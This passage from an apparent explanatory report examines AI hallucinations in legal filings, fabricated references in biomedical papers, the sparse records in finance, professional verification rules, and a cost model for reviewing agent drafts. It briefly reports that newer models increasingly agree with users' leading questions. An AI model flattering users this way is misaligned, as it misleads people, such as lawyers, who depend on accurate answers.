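The grading was fairly consistent. A fourth person regraded 48 answers without seeing the original grades and gave the same grade to 85.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.77.

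### What the vendors objected to

The first version of the study, released in 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI, which answers only from Thomson Reuters' collection of guides and templates, but not Westlaw's research tool. According to LawNext, Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching cases and statutes. The objection was fair, although the Stanford team had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times without success. Thomson Reuters then gave the team access. The Westlaw tool answered more questions correctly than Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

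LexisNexis objected to the Stanford test's broad definition of a hallucination. The company promised only "hallucination-free linked legal citations", meaning that each linked citation leads to a real document. That promise can be true even if 17% of the answers are wrong. LexisNexis also said it had released an improved version in late April 2024, just after the test. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on the current products, so its percentages don't measure how often those products fail.

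Newer models seem to invent far fewer sources. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* on a later Stanford study that repeated the original prompts for 50 widely cited behaviours of language models on twenty newer models. Nearly half of the behaviours had practically disappeared, and the newest models almost never invented references. But three faults had worsened, including the tendency to agree with the user. A lawyer who asks a leading question may therefore still get a bad answer supported by real cases.

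### Fabricated citations in court

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material in legal filings. It held 206 cases in July 2025 (NPR, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

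Several cases from 2026 show that a lawyer can fail to fix such an error even after someone has pointed it out. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations. The lawyer responsible admitted that he had revised the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a correction. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The lawyer led the AI subcommittee at a firm with its own AI rules and training for over 200 staff. The court made him pay $2,500 himself but did not sanction the firm, according to Brinsa. In another case, Techdirt's Masnick reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief that cited fake cases with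 one that cited more of them.

In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian, which understood that the precedent came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. If so, a rule about which AI tools prosecutors may use might not have prevented the mistake.

Charlotin told AFP, in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), that some lawyers whose filings contain hallucinations still win because they were right on the merits.

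### Why the count is not an error rate

Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November, he had logged 117 for the fourth, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. The latest figure will probably rise, because decisions take time to reach the database. Charlotin mostly attributes the decline to better models and tools. He told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

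The number of cases depends on much more than how often AI makes mistakes:

Recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × share that a court catches and discusses × share of those decisions that reach the database

Suppose people file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in a quarter, 2% contain a fake citation, and courts catch and discuss a fifth of those. If the database includes every such decision, it gains 400 cases. If people later file 400,000 documents and only 0.5% contain a fake citation, it again gains 400, although the error rate has fallen by three quarters. The count could also halve with no improvement in the filings if judges got tired of the problem and wrote about it half as often.

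Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. It doesn't track all fake citations. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), includes suspected and disputed cases. About 64% of its 100 entries involve people representing themselves and 18% involve lawyers. Lee warns that these shares don't establish which group makes more errors. That would require knowing how many filings each group prepared with AI.

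Still, a falling count is encouraging if AI-assisted filings have increased. The rate of fake citations in those filings would then have fallen faster than the count, provided courts catch the same share of fakes as before. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Summer associates file few briefs themselves, so the survey is only weak evidence about court filings.

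Fake citations are also the easiest errors to catch. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, offers a free tool that checks whether a cited case exists. According to Hicks, who writes for the organisation, noticing that a real case doesn't support the argument takes a careful read, and noticing that a later court set it aside takes a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case can catch a concession that the client didn't need to make. Hicks reports that in a Harvey test of AI-written briefs, even the best models sometimes made such concessions, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The decline in Charlotin's count provides little evidence about these errors, because an opponent who benefits from a needless concession has no reason to report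 it.

### Invented references in biology

Biology has better data because researchers can check millions of published references automatically. An audit of almost 2.5 million biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, found that one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist. The figure was one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

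*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead measured the share of references that could not be matched to any known title. It then subtracted the share from before language models were widely used, because typing and database errors had always left some references unmatched. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a server for biology papers that journals haven't yet reviewed, and 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers.

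Topaz's audit suggests that about 0.008% of references were fake in 2025, roughly a thirtieth of Zhao and colleagues' figure for PubMed Central. This estimate combines the 2025 rate of one affected paper in 458 with ThePrint's report that Topaz's team verified about 39 references per paper and found 4,046 fake ones in 2,810 papers, or 1.4 per affected paper. Practical Neurology notes that the audit left out references without a PubMed identifier. This likely explains part of the gap, since an invented paper often won't have one. Zhao and colleagues can't separate invented references from other new causes of failed matches. Both audits found a steep rise, but the true level is uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

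Neither result is an error rate for AI, because nobody knows how many of the papers' authors used it. Topaz's team also could not tell whether a given fake reference came from carelessness, deliberate misconduct or a paper mill, a business that sells fabricated papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the team's software had a precision of 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it flagged was not fabricated.

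Retractions and corrections are a much worse guide to the scale of the problem than these audits. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected, which means journals had acted on only about 45 of the 2,810. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) reports that a pharmaceutical journal left a paper unchanged for a year even though the paper cited a nonexistent article attributed to one of Retraction Watch's founders.

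When a journal does retract a paper, the notice can be informative. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the ageing brain that PNAS retracted in July 2026. The commentary's authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references, and most of the dozen or so it produced could not be found in public databases. They didn't check the result, perhaps because the task was clerical.

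These records cover references, not scientific conclusions. There seems to be no public list of failed replications or wrong results traced to an AI agent's data analysis, but this doesn't mean such errors are rare. As Phylo pointed out, a flawed analysis can still produce a tidy chart, and a later team that fails to reproduce the result may never learn which software the first team used.

### Finance has no comparable record

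No public database of AI errors in valuations, credit reviews or analysts' reports appears to exist either. The closest example is a KPMG publication about AI that contained many hallucinations, according to *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of* (Hale, 2026). The case shows that hallucinations can get past a large accounting and consulting firm, but the publication was not an audit or a valuation.

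Public records of AI errors are likely to be rare in finance. Court filings are usually public, and the opposing lawyer gains by finding a fake case in them. A bank's valuation workbook is usually confidential, and the bank has little reason to publicise an error it corrects internally. When a listed company corrects its accounts, investors learn that a figure was wrong, but not normally whether an AI agent produced it. The lack of known errors is therefore not evidence that agents are safer in finance than in law.

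### What professional rules require

Lawyers, rather than the developer, remain responsible for work they do with an AI tool, even if the tool has a high benchmark score. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and they must check its output as closely as the tool and the task require. Managing lawyers have to set policies, train staff and supervise their use of AI. The opinion is advisory, and each state has its own binding rules.

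One of its examples is close to the Marlow assignment. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to reread them all if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the documents and found them accurate. A score from someone else's benchmark would be weaker support for reducing the checking, because that test used different documents and probably a different harness.

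Some courts have added more specific duties. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2026 rule change that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule covers invented and misdescribed cases but not weak arguments, which still fall under the general duty of competence.

Rules in finance focus more on the system that produces a number. In 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on the models that banks use to make estimates. It called for people independent of a model's developers to validate it by examining its method and inputs, monitoring it in use and comparing its estimates with actual outcomes. Under that approach, a bank would have to examine both the agent and any valuation workbook it builds, since the workbook is also a model. The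 guidance long predates today's agents, so a bank has to check how its regulator's current guidance applies to them.

FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reminded its members in June 2024 that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. A broker that uses an agent must still supervise the resulting work.

Biologists answer mainly to journals, universities and funders. PNAS, for example, holds authors fully responsible for AI-generated content and requires them to verify it.

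### When checking costs more than it saves

These duties take time, so a fast agent doesn't necessarily make the whole job faster. Suppose an associate needs eight hours to write a memo on a company's contracts. An agent can draft it in minutes, and a lawyer spends half an hour on instructions and small fixes. A quick review, in which the lawyer reads the memo and checks the clauses it cites, takes two hours. A full review, in which the lawyer also reads the contracts for anything the agent missed, takes five hours.

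Suppose also that 30 of every 100 agent drafts contain a serious error. The quick review finds the error in 20 of those drafts, and the full review finds it in 28. Each error found takes two hours to repair. The associate working alone leaves a serious error in 4 of every 100 memos. All these numbers are invented, but the 30 is close to the share of answers on Legal Research Bench that missed a criterion of the highest weight.

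Expected cost = working time + chance of a missed error × cost of that error

| Method | Working time | Missed errors per 100 memos | Cost if a missed error costs 20 hours | Cost if it costs 100 hours | Cost if it costs 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associate alone | 8.0 hours | 4 | 8.8 | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| Agent and quick review | 2.9 hours | 10 | 4.9 | 12.9 | 22.9 |
| Agent and full review | 6.1 hours | 2 | 6.5 | 8.1 | 10.1 |

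The quick review takes the least working time, saving almost two thirds of the associate's time. It is also the best option when the hours lost to missed errors are included, as long as a missed error loses the firm less than about 40 hours. Above that, the full review is better. Above 85 hours, the firm would do better to let the associate write the memo than to use the agent with a quick review.

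The full review saves time here only because the reviewer reads the contracts but doesn't have to write the memo. If the review took eight hours instead of five, the agent would save no working time. A full review is most likely to save no time when the main risk is an omission, like the landlord's consent missing from Marlow Memo A. In a data room with thousands of documents, a full review would repeat most of the original work.

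Long drafts, like those some agents wrote on Legal Research Bench, also take more work to verify because, as Magesh and colleagues note, a reader has to check each statement and citation.

In the Los Angeles trial, students with an AI assistant missed one of 32 cases with a defect in the last payment date, but two of the 11 with the most serious defects. Journals did far worse with fake references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to publication and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. The students had a specific question to answer about each document, while journal reviewers mostly judge the science and seldom look up every reference. A firm that wants its reviewers to miss few errors should probably give them a list of specific points to check. It is unclear whether anyone has measured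 what lawyers or bankers miss when they review an agent's finished work.

If a better agent made a serious error in only 6 drafts out of 100 and the quick review still found two thirds of these errors, the review would leave 2 errors per 100 memos, half as many as the associate alone, and take about 2.6 hours. The agent with a quick review would then be better than the associate however much a missed error cost. But people may check less carefully once errors become rare. If the reviewer found only 1 of the 6 errors, 5 would remain, and the associate would again be the safer choice for a client who could lose a great deal from one mistake.

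A firm's own calculation also leaves out the burden its errors place on other people. When a brief cites a fake case, the opposing lawyers and the judge spend time looking for it, as New York judge Linda Kevins noted in a January 2026 ruling that AFP reported. Courts sometimes make the responsible lawyer pay for part of that time. According to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California attorney from an insurance case over fictitious citations and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs.
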